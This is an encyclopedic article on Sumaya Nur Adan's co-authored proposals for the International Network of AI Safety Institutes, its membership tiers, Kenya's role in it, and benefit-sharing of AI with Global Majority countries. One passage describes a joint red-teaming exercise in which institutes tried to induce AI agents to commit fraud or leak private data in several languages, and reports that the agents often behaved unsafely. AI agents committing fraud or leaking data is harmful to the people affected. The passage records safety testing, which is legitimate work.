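# Sumaya Nur Adan on the network of AI Safety Institutes and the inclusion of the Global South

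## Adan's career and writings, and how the Network began

Sumaya Nur Adan is a researcher in law and AI governance who writes about how governments can cooperate on the safety of the most capable AI systems, and how countries that do not build such systems can gain a say in the rules and a share of the benefits. Much of this work concerns the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Nine countries and the European Union launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, and it has since changed its name. Kenya was the only African member. Adan is the first-named author of an early proposal for how the Network should work and of two longer papers on access to AI. All three have co-authors, so the positions in them are not Adan's alone.

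### Career

Adan took a law degree at Strathmore University in Nairobi and then an MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms at Cambridge. A profile that the University of Cambridge published before the master's course lists research on facial recognition, legal liability for AI, autonomous weapons and digital relations between China and Africa. It also lists work for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants international law to limit weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Adan argued for such rules at the United Nations on the Campaign's behalf. The later work on AI safety deals with a similar situation, in which a few states can build the technology and the others have to press for limits through international bodies.

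Adan began working on benefit-sharing, meaning the fair distribution of AI's gains and of safe access to AI, during a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, where Adan studied international models for it. In 2024 Adan was a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS said Adan's research looked for ways to bring more of the world into AI policy, with an emphasis on the Global South. Adan has also contributed to the African Commission's work on AI and human rights, to a UN advisory board on multilateral cooperation, and to work on the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk.

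Adan then worked for the British government as an AI risk adviser in the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the UK's science and technology department, and still held that post when giving a talk on benefit-sharing at the University of Oxford. Adan has since left the post, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, now lists Adan as a research affiliate. Its *International AI Governance* page lists the field's main themes as sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war. Adan's papers deal mostly with the first two, and with how measures to spread the benefits can also spread the risks.

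### What an AI Safety Institute does

An AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government or government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for safety. Some of these bodies now use "security" in their names. Their characteristic tool is the evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do and how it behaves, especially where it could cause serious harm. An institute gets access to a model, sometimes before the company releases it, and its staff give the model tasks related to a particular danger, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. This takes skill, partly because the staff must draw out abilities that an ordinary user would never come across.

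Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the idea of AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, governments, AI companies, civil society groups and researchers discussed the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Governments had a practical reason to want their own institutes. Companies develop nearly all frontier AI and hold most of the expertise about it, so a ministry without technical staff can do little more than rely on a developer's claims about what a new model can do. Governments also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they are reluctant to share with companies. For this reason, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, consider AISIs well placed to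 run evaluations that touch on national security.

The same three authors acknowledge that the tests were still immature in 2024. Existing methods could not establish whether a system might act autonomously in unexpected ways, and nobody knew how well test results carried over to the real world. Access was also fragile, because companies gave the British and American institutes early access to models and technical details under voluntary agreements. Adan and colleagues suggest that the companies agreed largely because they were located in those two countries and so felt pressure from the governments there. If they are right, a government with no frontier developer on its territory could set up a well-staffed institute and still have no models to test before release.

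"AI Safety Institute" has also been a loose label from the beginning, covering bodies with rather different powers. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop where experts suggested that AISIs could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate the work of third parties. But the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* found that many institutes were still setting themselves up, and that their public work so far amounted to evaluations by the UK institute, the drafting of codes of practice and some broad international coordination. The Centre also noted that, unlike the national institutes, the EU AI Office enforces a binding law, the EU's AI Act, and that the EU office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre have wider remits and must weigh safety against aims such as innovation and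 the adoption of AI.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The next summit after Bletchley took place in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May a group of governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, agreeing to build a network of their institutes. Because this was only a statement of intent, accounts differ on when the Network began. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, dates the launch to Seoul, while the members themselves used the word "launch" for their first meeting, six months later. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged the members to use those months to settle objectives, deliverables and timelines.

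Other outside groups also offered advice. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, published a brief on how the Network could advance cooperation between governments. In November, Adan, Guest and Araujo published theirs, which proposed priorities for the Network and different classes of membership. Less than two weeks before the meeting, many basic matters were still open, and the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who could join or how members would make decisions. Adan and colleagues thought the Network was better regarded as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right.

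The meeting took place on 20 and 21 November 2024. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed institutes and offices from ten members:

- Australia
- Canada
- the European Union, through the European Commission
- France
- Japan
- Kenya
- the Republic of Korea
- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

The list differed a little from the one at Seoul. Germany and Italy, which had signed there in their own right, now took part only through the EU. Kenya was new. China and the United Arab Emirates were absent, although both were developing AI close to the frontier. The organisers called the ten "initial" members, which suggested that they expected more to join.

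The members described themselves as technical organisations, and the organisers expected most attendees to be scientific and technical staff, with few diplomats or national leaders. According to ANSA's *International network of AI safety institutes makes debut* (2024), the Network chose four priority areas: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The first three are work that institutes already do at home, while inclusion concerns who gets to take part. The Network had made little progress on this, with only one African state among its ten members. *Safer together* raised a more general doubt about whether a collaborative body could govern a technology so closely tied to national security and competitiveness.

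### The Global Majority and the problem behind the work

Adan usually calls the countries on the outside the "Global Majority", a term close in meaning to "Global South". *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) uses the variant "Global AI Majority" and defines it as the population of a group of countries, mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. The frontier AI states, by contrast, are the few countries where companies develop the most capable systems.

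The definition goes by region, and its boundaries are unclear. Singapore is in Southeast Asia, yet it is rich, has its own AI safety body and was a founding member of the Network. India falls within the definition but is also building considerable AI capabilities of its own. China, which the Network left out, is not in any of the listed regions and is a frontier state in any case. The term therefore works better as a rough name for the position of countries that will live with frontier AI without much control over it than as a list of countries with the same interests. Adan and colleagues themselves call the regions diverse and base their case on the difficulties they share.

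Those difficulties begin with hardware. Training and running large models takes data centres full of specialised chips, and most countries have few of them. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that the world had 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in September 2025, about 75% of it in the United States. These figures measure control better than access, since a firm in Nairobi can rent computing power in Virginia or use an American model over the internet, but whoever owns the data centre or the model can set the price and terms or withdraw the service. The 2024 paper describes other barriers: a shortage of digital infrastructure more generally, training data that come mostly from the English-speaking world, and skilled people being drawn to a few centres.

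The dangers are not concentrated in the same way. Someone can use AI against a country that builds none, and an autonomous cyberattack or a new pathogen would not stop at the borders of the country where the model was trained. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, expect the risks to fall hardest on states with the fewest resources to absorb a shock. Their best example is Costa Rica, where a ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies, led to a national emergency and cost around 2.4% of a year's GDP. The attack came before the current generation of AI models, so it shows how exposed a small state can be but is weak evidence of how much AI adds to the danger.

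Another of their figures is wrong. They put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion. The continent's yearly output is trillions of dollars, so $4.12 billion is a small fraction of one per cent. Their argument doesn't depend on this figure, but the evidence for its economic part is weaker than they imply.

Together, these points describe the problem that runs through all of Adan's work. A handful of states hold the models, computing power and expertise, so they largely decide which risks the world will run. Everyone else shares those risks, with little say in the decision and an uncertain share of the gains. Wider access is an obvious remedy, but AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and harmful applications. A model that helps a laboratory design medicines may also help someone design a toxin. Frontier states cite this danger when they restrict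 access, though they also have commercial reasons. They will ignore a proposal to share that doesn't address their security concerns, and Adan's co-authored papers generally accept that constraint.

### Main writings

Adan's main works so far, all of them joint, are these:

- 18 October 2024 (lead author): *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper by Adan, Trager and ten colleagues, looks for ways to give the Global AI Majority more access to AI and more say over it while meeting the concerns of frontier states.
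- November 2024 (lead author): *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo, advises the Network on its priorities, its structure and its methods of cooperation.
- 3 February 2025 (contributor): *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which came out again in January 2026, deals with the series of summits that began at Bletchley.
- August 2025 (co-author): *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, with Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams as first authors and Wiaterek among the others, takes up AI safety from the position of African countries.
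- 22 September 2025 (third author): the article by Wiaterek and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argues that spending on safety helps poorer countries to innovate.
- 1 December 2025 (lead author): Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a paper with 19 authors, combine the redistribution of economic gains and the transfer of technology with non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from people who would misuse them.

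The 2025 works appeared in a different political climate from those of 2024. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan write that the Paris summit of February 2025 celebrated investment and treated regulation as a possible obstacle, and that an African summit in Kigali later that year focused more on AI's promise for development than on its risks. An author who wanted safety on the agenda now had to show governments what they would gain from it, and the September 2025 article is largely an attempt to do that.

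The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published further research on related subjects in 2026. On 15 July it released a follow-up to the summit paper, and on 24 September a paper on fairer cooperation over computing power, with a role for the G20 group of large economies.

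## The 2024 proposal for the Network: priorities, membership tiers and a secretariat

In November 2024 the Network had ten members and a date for its first meeting, but few rules. Adan and colleagues proposed some in a commentary for IAPS, which covers what the members should work on, who should belong and on what terms, and how to organise the joint work. They present their membership scheme as one possible vision, and some parts of it are much less detailed than others.

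### Choosing the work

Because the members could not take on everything, Adan and colleagues propose three criteria for choosing the Network's priorities. A topic should be urgent and important for safety, and require government action. It should suit the AISIs' strengths, which lie in technical safety work rather than AI policy in general. Joint work on it should also achieve more than the institutes could separately. This last criterion is probably the most demanding, because an institute can do plenty of useful safety research alone. They think standards, information sharing and evaluations, three of the areas that governments had named at Seoul, meet the criteria particularly well.

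On standards, Adan and colleagues single out the safety frameworks that AI companies promised at Seoul, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models reach particular levels of capability. To their knowledge, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published one by then, and there was little agreement on what a framework had to contain. The Network has no power to set standards, but its technical staff could test which safety measures reduce which risks and work out how to check that companies do what they promised. The proposal would not have the Network address what level of risk is acceptable, because that is more a question of values than of evidence. This is a large omission for the Global Majority, which bears part of the risk and would need another forum to have a say in how much is acceptable.

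Institutes can share some information with little risk, such as how they were set up, which models they think need testing, what software they use and what they count as an AI incident. Sharing details of a model's architecture, or techniques for drawing out its hidden abilities, is harder because these could help a rival build stronger systems. Test results fall in between. Sharing them would reduce duplicated work and inform institutes that have no access to the models, but companies may give less access if they expect the results to be shared, and some results bear on national security. Adan and colleagues suggest secure channels like those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body that helps national financial intelligence units exchange data.

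Evaluations were already the core of the institutes' work. Cooperation could speed up the search for better methods, and common procedures would make it easier for a company to work with evaluators in several countries. However, the three authors suggested that methods for testing national security risks might best stay among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

### Three classes of member

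The organisers had hinted that the Network would grow, and Adan and colleagues see good reasons for it. AI's dangers cross borders, common practices are more useful when more countries follow them, and new members could bring money and staff and notice problems that existing members miss. Adan and colleagues also warn that newcomers might have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, and that some existing members would be reluctant to work with rivals. They therefore propose tiered membership, with different rights and duties for each class of member.

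| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AISI or an equivalent national body | A full vote, leadership of working groups, access to all shared resources | Take part in all activities, lead working groups, help run the Network |
| Associate | Countries with some focus on AI safety whose government work on it is still nascent | Places in working groups, some shared resources, a seat without a vote when the Network takes decisions | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
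| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, academic institutions and companies with relevant expertise | Places in particular groups or projects, selected resources | Give expert advice, work on projects, support public engagement |

Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, since they would see everything the Network shares. They would set the criteria for admitting observers, to keep the group from becoming unwieldy.

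The membership criteria are loose. Adan and colleagues do not define an "equivalent national body", say how many staff or how large a budget a "well-resourced" institute needs, or describe how an associate could become a core member. These gaps are forgivable in a short paper written in the weeks before a conference, but they leave a lot of discretion to whoever first applies the rules.

### Secretariat, working groups and money

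The British and American institutes, with help from other parts of the US government, were already organising the Network. Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat to formalise this work. Representatives of the most developed institutes, at that time probably those of Britain and the United States, would hold permanent positions. One to three other core members would join them temporarily, and associates and observers would have ways to give their views. The secretariat would arrange meetings, help members share information and give other international bodies a point of contact. Adan and colleagues did not want it to become a power centre, and they expected more of its positions to rotate as other countries' institutes matured.

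The Future Society's essay *Safer together* considers simpler ways to host a secretariat. Moving it from country to country spreads influence, but institutional memory is lost with each move. Keeping it permanently in one country gives continuity, but other members may see it as biased. The UN or the OECD could host it and bring in countries without institutes, but their procedures are slow and their wider interests might draw attention away from frontier AI. The design by Adan and colleagues relies on two permanent members for continuity and tries to reduce perceived bias by adding rotating members. This could reduce it only among core members, because no one else could hold a rotating position.

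Working groups made up of the members with the most to contribute would do most of the work. Standing groups would handle lasting concerns, such as monitoring harms and incidents. Project groups would run for a fixed period and produce something specific, such as one kind of evaluation. They would also let the Network try working with outsiders at little risk, since a partnership that went badly would end with the project.

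Adan and colleagues also propose joint funding to pay for the secretariat and the groups, and to support members that could not otherwise afford to take part. In the long run, each member might owe a contribution based on factors such as its GDP. Until then, contributions could be voluntary, and companies or foundations might sponsor particular projects if the Network had stricter transparency rules. Joint funding may be the proposal's most valuable idea for poorer countries, though a voluntary fund would depend on donors continuing to give.

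### China, the companies and unreleased models

China was hard to fit into a network of institutes. It had shown some willingness to talk about safety, but it had no official national AISI, and the American government in particular was worried about Chinese misuse of AI. As a compromise between full membership and exclusion, Adan and colleagues suggest that the Chinese government could become an associate, able to work on shared concerns while core members kept their distance on matters such as human rights. Britain had done something similar at Bletchley, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings. If even associate status went too far, the Network could admit individual scientists or institutions as observers. They suggest a policy institute at Tsinghua University; the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built tools for testing models; and a think tank within China's industry ministry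 that runs its own evaluations.

In this case, a state with substantial expertise would get associate rank for geopolitical reasons, the same rank as a state that had barely begun work on safety. That may be the only way to include China in the Network, but it weakens the claim that the tiers simply reflect capacity.

AI companies would be observers at most. They know more than anyone about some technical questions, and a group working on evaluation methods would benefit from their expertise. But critics already thought the institutes were too close to the industry, so Adan and colleagues would keep companies out of groups that set the Network's priorities. They also suggest limiting companies to certain meetings or to formal consultations, and admitting only those that honour their existing voluntary commitments on safety, which would give companies that want to take part a reason to keep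 those commitments.

Adan and two co-authors are firmest about unreleased models, advising against sharing the early access that companies gave the British and American institutes with the whole Network for the time being. Sharing it would have let more institutes run tests before release, and companies would not have needed a separate arrangement with each. But technical details could help others copy a dangerous capability, especially if they leaked from a member with weak cybersecurity. Companies would want to choose whom they dealt with, and the British and American institutes might not want to give up their special position. The Network also had no way to pressure a company. Their position was realistic in 2024, but it leaves a member without a frontier developer dependent on whatever the better-placed institutes choose to pass on.

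### Where Kenya would fall

Adan and colleagues do not assign Kenya to a tier, so its place in their scheme can only be inferred from the entry tests. Kenya joined the network in 2024 with a diplomat rather than a dedicated institute. Opoku explains in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* that President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, and that Thigo's office acts as Kenya's diplomatic mission for emerging technologies. Thigo led the delegation to San Francisco, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya launched a national AI strategy only in March 2025.

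An office that mainly does diplomacy is hard to call the equivalent of an AISI, so on a strict reading Kenya would be an associate. It could stay in working groups and attend when others took decisions, but it could not vote, lead a group or hold a rotating position in the secretariat, and it would see only part of what the Network shared. In return, it would not have to host meetings or help run the Network, and a joint fund might pay for its staff to take part. It is not obvious that this would be a real demotion, since the Network had no voting rules in 2024 and Kenya had no formal vote to lose. But Kenya was equal on paper to nine much richer members, and formal tiers would have given it a lower rank.

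Kenya could stay in the top tier under a looser reading of the rule. In their mission statement, the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves as institutes "and government mandated offices", which can include an envoy's office. CSIS also expected new institutes to follow in France and Australia, which, like Kenya, had joined without an official one. But two French research institutions were already building a national programme to test general-purpose models, so France could have claimed an equivalent body much more easily than Kenya. The rule might well have moved Kenya, the only African member, to a lower tier while keeping France in the core, even though neither had an official institute. More time would not have changed the result much, as Kimaiyo reported in *Kenya moves towards AI policy* that Kenya was still working towards an AI policy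 in September 2026.

### Votes and efficiency

The main reason for membership tiers is to help the Network get things done. Adan and colleagues worry that a larger group will agree only to what its least ambitious members accept, and they note that FATF, the World Trade Organization and the International Organization for Standardization all have different classes of member. If every country had to have the same rights, the existing members would probably admit very few new ones.

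The proposal would leave most of the Global Majority without a vote. Voting depends on having an institute, which any government may found, but these countries lack the money and scarce specialists it takes. Adan and colleagues think it might be wasteful for every country to have one, and they mention regional institutes as an alternative. Others have since developed this idea for Africa, and the European Union already takes part in the Network this way. A regional institute could qualify for a vote, but a whole continent would then share one vote while Singapore had its own.

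Security only partly explains the proposal's design. It is a good reason to limit who sees dangerous test methods or a company's secrets. But Adan and colleagues would keep the most sensitive material from the Network as a whole, possibly including some core members, so a vote would not bring access to it. A country could help decide which languages the institutes test in, or which incidents they monitor, without seeing anything secret. The proposal ties votes to access, but separating them would meet much of the objection with little risk to security.

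The countries outside the ten had no standing in the Network, so associate or observer status would have been a gain for most of them. It would be unfair to compare the tiers only with a Network in which everybody votes, because no government was offering one.

### A summit with two tracks

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* proposes a related design for the AI summits, dividing them into two tracks. Its primary authors are Lucia Velasco, Charles Martinet, Henry de Zoete and Robert Trager. Adan is one of many secondary co-authors, and the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and Track 2 with AI in the public interest and its wider effects on society. Possible criteria for Track 1 include a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over the leading developers, a concentration of expert talent,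 and regulation that is in place or under way. Track 2 would include a broader set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by a steering committee of Track 1 members.

This division is in some ways stricter than the one in the IAPS commentary, because a government can decide to found an institute but can't decide to have a frontier AI company. Associates of the Network would also work on the same problems as core members, while Track 2 countries would mainly discuss opportunities and social effects as a smaller group dealt with the dangers. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host or vote on the host. Hosting would rotate among regions where feasible, but a region with no Track 1 country would have no candidate. Kenya's best hope of joining Track 1 would be the criterion on regulation, since frameworks that are still developing would count.

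The two papers differ most over China and the AI companies. China would easily meet the summit paper's capability criteria for Track 1, while the Network proposal offers it associate status at best. The leading AI companies would also join Track 1, perhaps as observers if only countries could be members. This is partly because a summit produces political commitments, which require the largest developers to be present, while an institute handles technical information that it may not want them to have. The summit paper's secretariat is closer to the Network proposal's, with a small permanent team and additional staff from each host.

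### What happened after San Francisco

The United States became the Network's first chair in November 2024, according to the launch fact sheet (2024) from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. Britain has since taken over the central role as Network Coordinator. Ministers announced the change on 9 December 2025 in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and confirmed the Network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

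MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported the Network's change of name. Its purpose had also narrowed. In 2024 the members spoke of a common understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them, and of sharing AI's benefits with countries at every stage of development. The UK government now described the aim as shared, internationally recognised ways of measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do, which would lead to public trust and adoption. Nearly the whole programme now consisted of evaluations, one of the three priorities that Adan and colleagues had recommended.

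The joint tests show how the members have divided the work in practice. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in November 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. The second, in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Kenya among the participants but not the United States. The American institute is missing again from the list for the third exercise, which the members published in July 2025 and which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls their largest to date. (UK AISI is the British institute.)

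The third exercise tested AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. In one half, the institutes tried to get two agents to commit fraud or leak private information, in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 fraud tasks, most of them adapted from existing datasets. Kenya wrote ten new ones, including some on phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agents would need for them. Its staff also translated the tasks into Kiswahili and judged the agents' behaviour in that language. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, and the better of the two reached about 57% in its best language. The top figure in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversation was about 99%, but UK AISI treats the comparison as a rough indication because the sets of tasks were small and the models differed.

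AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases. The Network therefore needed people fluent in each language, and Kenya could supply them for Kiswahili. In the other half of the testing, on cyberattacks, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and Kenya helped to analyse the transcripts. Kenya's role was much what one would expect of an active associate, although no one had put that rank in writing.

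Attendance at meetings was less even. Australia's Department of Industry lists the United States but not Kenya among the participants in the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The department gives no reason for Kenya's absence. If the reason was cost, a joint fund would have solved the problem.

The Network's output has since become more practical. In early 2026 UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported agreement that tests should account for different languages and cultures, but listed what evaluators should share or withhold as an open question. By their meeting in Seoul that July, the members had completed their first best-practice guidance, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable. The guidance partly achieves the consensus on evaluations that Adan and colleagues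 wanted, but it does not address their main suggestion on standards, which concerned what companies should promise to do when a test goes badly.

The members have followed the proposal much less on structure. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the original ten members, with no distinction of rank, and mentions no separate secretariat. So the Network has neither the tiers nor the growth they were meant to allow. Having a single coordinating country is simpler than the arrangement Adan and colleagues designed, and has perhaps worked out better. Their plan would probably have given a permanent position to the United States, which later dropped out of the lists of participants in two joint tests, though it remained a member.

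American money proved even less dependable. At the launch, NIST announced that USAID, the American aid agency, would set aside $3.8 million that fiscal year for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries, the only pledge in the announcement meant specifically for such countries. In March 2025 the US government cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the agency stopped delivering aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025). Congress then withdrew $7.9 billion in foreign affairs funding, most of it for programmes that USAID used to run. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) found several AI projects among those cut, including one with the Mozilla Foundation on responsible computing in Kenya and other countries. Neither account traces the $3.8 million, some of which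 may have been spent before the cuts.

Kenya has meanwhile looked for partners directly. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Thigo said in September 2026 that the country was working with others, including Australia and Britain, on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety. Later that month, days after Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats, the country signed a declaration with the company on responsible AI and research, according to Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026). Adan and colleagues had expected companies to prefer dealing with governments one at a time, though they had the British and American governments in mind.

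## Widening access to AI without spreading dangerous capabilities

Membership in the Network lets a government help test AI, but it doesn't provide a model to use or the chips to run one. Adan is the lead author of two white papers on access, *Voice and Access in AI* (October 2024) and the *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (December 2025). Only she and Chinasa Okolo worked on both, but the papers read as one developing argument about how to share AI while addressing frontier states' security concerns.

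### Why access is scarce

In the 2024 paper, Adan and colleagues examine four barriers: scarce computing power, concentrated development, English-centred data and unevenly spread talent. The United States and China together hold 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI* (2026). Brookings counts only 32 countries with data centres built for AI.

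These barriers reinforce one another. Suppose a university in Dakar has no computers that can train a large model. Its best graduates leave for places that have them, so fewer people remain to assemble good data in Wolof. Without that data, models handle Wolof badly and earn too little in Senegal to pay for better computers. A government can, in principle, buy chips and fund scholarships, but it has much less power over concentration, since the companies that own the strongest models decide who may use them.

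Frontier states then add their own restrictions because AI is dual-use and a government can't tell in advance who will misuse a model. Restricting a model loses the government some sales and goodwill, but sharing it with a recipient who misuses it may cause severe harm, which may reach the government's own territory. A cautious state therefore loses little, while much of the loss falls on countries that wanted the model for clinics or farms.

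Security isn't the only obstacle. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who later co-wrote the framework with Adan, name three others in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025): the lack of common norms on matters such as intellectual property, companies' doubts about profits and regulation in poorer markets, and shortages of skills and infrastructure there. If they are right, many countries would still have poor access after frontier states lifted every restriction.

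### From a national model to supervised use

Adan and colleagues assess how feasible various routes to AI are for the Global AI Majority. The routes range from a country building its own model to having structured access to a deployed one, where it uses the model under conditions the provider sets.

A national model offers the most control, because the government or a local company chooses its languages and purposes, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. But training a frontier model takes more computing power than most countries have. India has a shared national pool of more than 34,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and Mexico is investing in a supercomputer with 14,480, according to the World Economic Forum. Both are large economies, so a smaller model is a more realistic aim for most governments. Nigeria already has one, the open-source, multilingual N-ATLAS V1.

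Structured access costs far less to start. The developer typically keeps the model's weights, the numbers set during training, on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can check users' identities, record what they do, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. A hospital can begin within days without owning a data centre, but it has to accept the developer's price and rules and the possibility that the service will end.

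A middle option is to adapt an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A country can run the model on its own machines and train it further on local data, at a fraction of the cost of building one from scratch. But users can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

The routes that give a recipient the most independence give the provider the least control over misuse. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing sharing the resources for AI development, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the financial proceeds. Sharing resources does most for countries that want to develop AI themselves, but it could spread dangerous technology and slow progress at the frontier. Sharing access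 is perhaps easier to arrange, provided that someone guards against malicious use. Sharing proceeds gives recipients the most choice, but Dennis and colleagues concede that it is hard to put into practice and may do little for self-determination. Three of them had worked on Adan's 2024 paper, and Adan commented on theirs but was not an author.

### Three remedies

To get past this conflict, Adan and colleagues propose interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance.

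Interest alignment means widening access in ways that also benefit frontier states. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, describes how the United States might offer money, or monitored access to private cutting-edge models, to states that join a coalition on safe AI development. The partners would get technology they could not build, and the United States would get more countries following common safety rules, a benefit that an appeal to fairness alone would not offer.

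Participatory architecture concerns who takes part in decisions. The 2024 paper recommends stronger regional bodies, through which countries with little individual influence could speak together. A month later, Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed membership tiers for the Network that apply the same idea cautiously. The tiers would have brought in many more countries but given most of them no vote.

Safety assurance covers mechanisms that widen access while addressing the security concerns of those who grant it. A provider might verify that a user is a public laboratory, keep records of use and block a few hazardous subjects. A country that wanted to host a model itself might first have to show that thieves could not easily copy the weights. The frontier state could then widen access in steps as a recipient met the conditions, instead of only granting or refusing it outright. How far access can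 widen this way depends on how well the checks work, and the institutes' own tests were immature when the paper came out.

Assurance of this kind is also one-sided. It reassures the provider that the recipient will behave, but a health ministry that builds its services on a foreign model needs to know that the provider won't withdraw it. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, February 2026), a paper for the G7 group of rich democracies, calls for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Robert Trager, second author on Adan's 2024 paper, is one of its co-authors. A guarantee like this would give recipients the assurance they lack, although frontier states would give up a useful source of pressure.

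The paper's near-term recommendations are much less contentious: better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. None of them involves handing over a dangerous model, so frontier states have little reason to object on security grounds, and countries can start before the harder questions are settled.

### The framework of 2025

Fourteen months later, the second paper made safety part of the definition of benefit-sharing. Adan and colleagues count only distribution and access "under conditions of safety", so a transfer that ignored safety would not qualify. The GovAI report instead defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits, and treats security problems as a possible result of those efforts.

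The framework has three pillars:

- **Redistribution of economic gains.** Part of the money that AI earns would go to countries that would otherwise receive little of it. The GovAI report describes several ways to do this, among them company pledges to give away profits above a threshold, a multilateral fund, and a bond that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends internationally.
- **Technology transfer and capacity-building.** Countries would receive technology together with the skills to run and adapt it. A donated data centre is of little use without engineers and reliable electricity.
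- **Non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.** The first two pillars have to operate without helping people who would misuse AI, which puts limits on what anyone transfers and to whom.

Compared with the 2024 paper, the framework adds money and gives safety its own pillar, but it puts less emphasis on giving countries a say in decisions. Participatory architecture was one of the three remedies in 2024, but none of the framework's three pillars is about sharing decisions, although Adan and colleagues still discuss the obstacles to fair AI governance. A country could do well under all three pillars and still have to accept terms written by others.

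The framework also sets out prerequisites for readiness, because access brings few benefits to a country that can't use it. The near-term steps proposed in 2024 would address largely the same shortages that Wiaterek and Snoeij describe, so the same spending on connections, data and training would serve both papers' plans. Making readiness a condition carries some danger, however, because the countries with the greatest need would wait longest for access. This is presumably why the second pillar combines capacity-building with technology transfer instead of leaving recipients to build capacity on their own.

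### Licensing as a worked example

Some of the mechanisms came out of an Oxford Martin School workshop, whose participants also contributed to the framework. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) presents some of them. One, a cooperative approach to intellectual property, relates to all three pillars.

The model comes from global health. In a patent pool, several owners combine their patents, and manufacturers license them on standard terms. Differentiated licensing lets an owner charge less in poorer countries. According to the Initiative, both helped spread life-saving medicines. For AI, the Initiative suggests patent pools for important techniques, open licences with safeguards, copyright exceptions that make research and adaptation cheaper, and "sandboxes" where developers can experiment for local needs.

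A health ministry might, for example, want a proprietary model to help nurses in rural clinics. Under the first pillar, a reduced licence fee would keep more of the gains in the country, though the ministry would get a discount, not a share of the developer's profits. Under the second, the licence would let local engineers adapt the model to the country's languages and diseases, and they would learn from the work. Under the third, the licence would limit the model to health work, require secure hosting and forbid the ministry from passing the model on to others.

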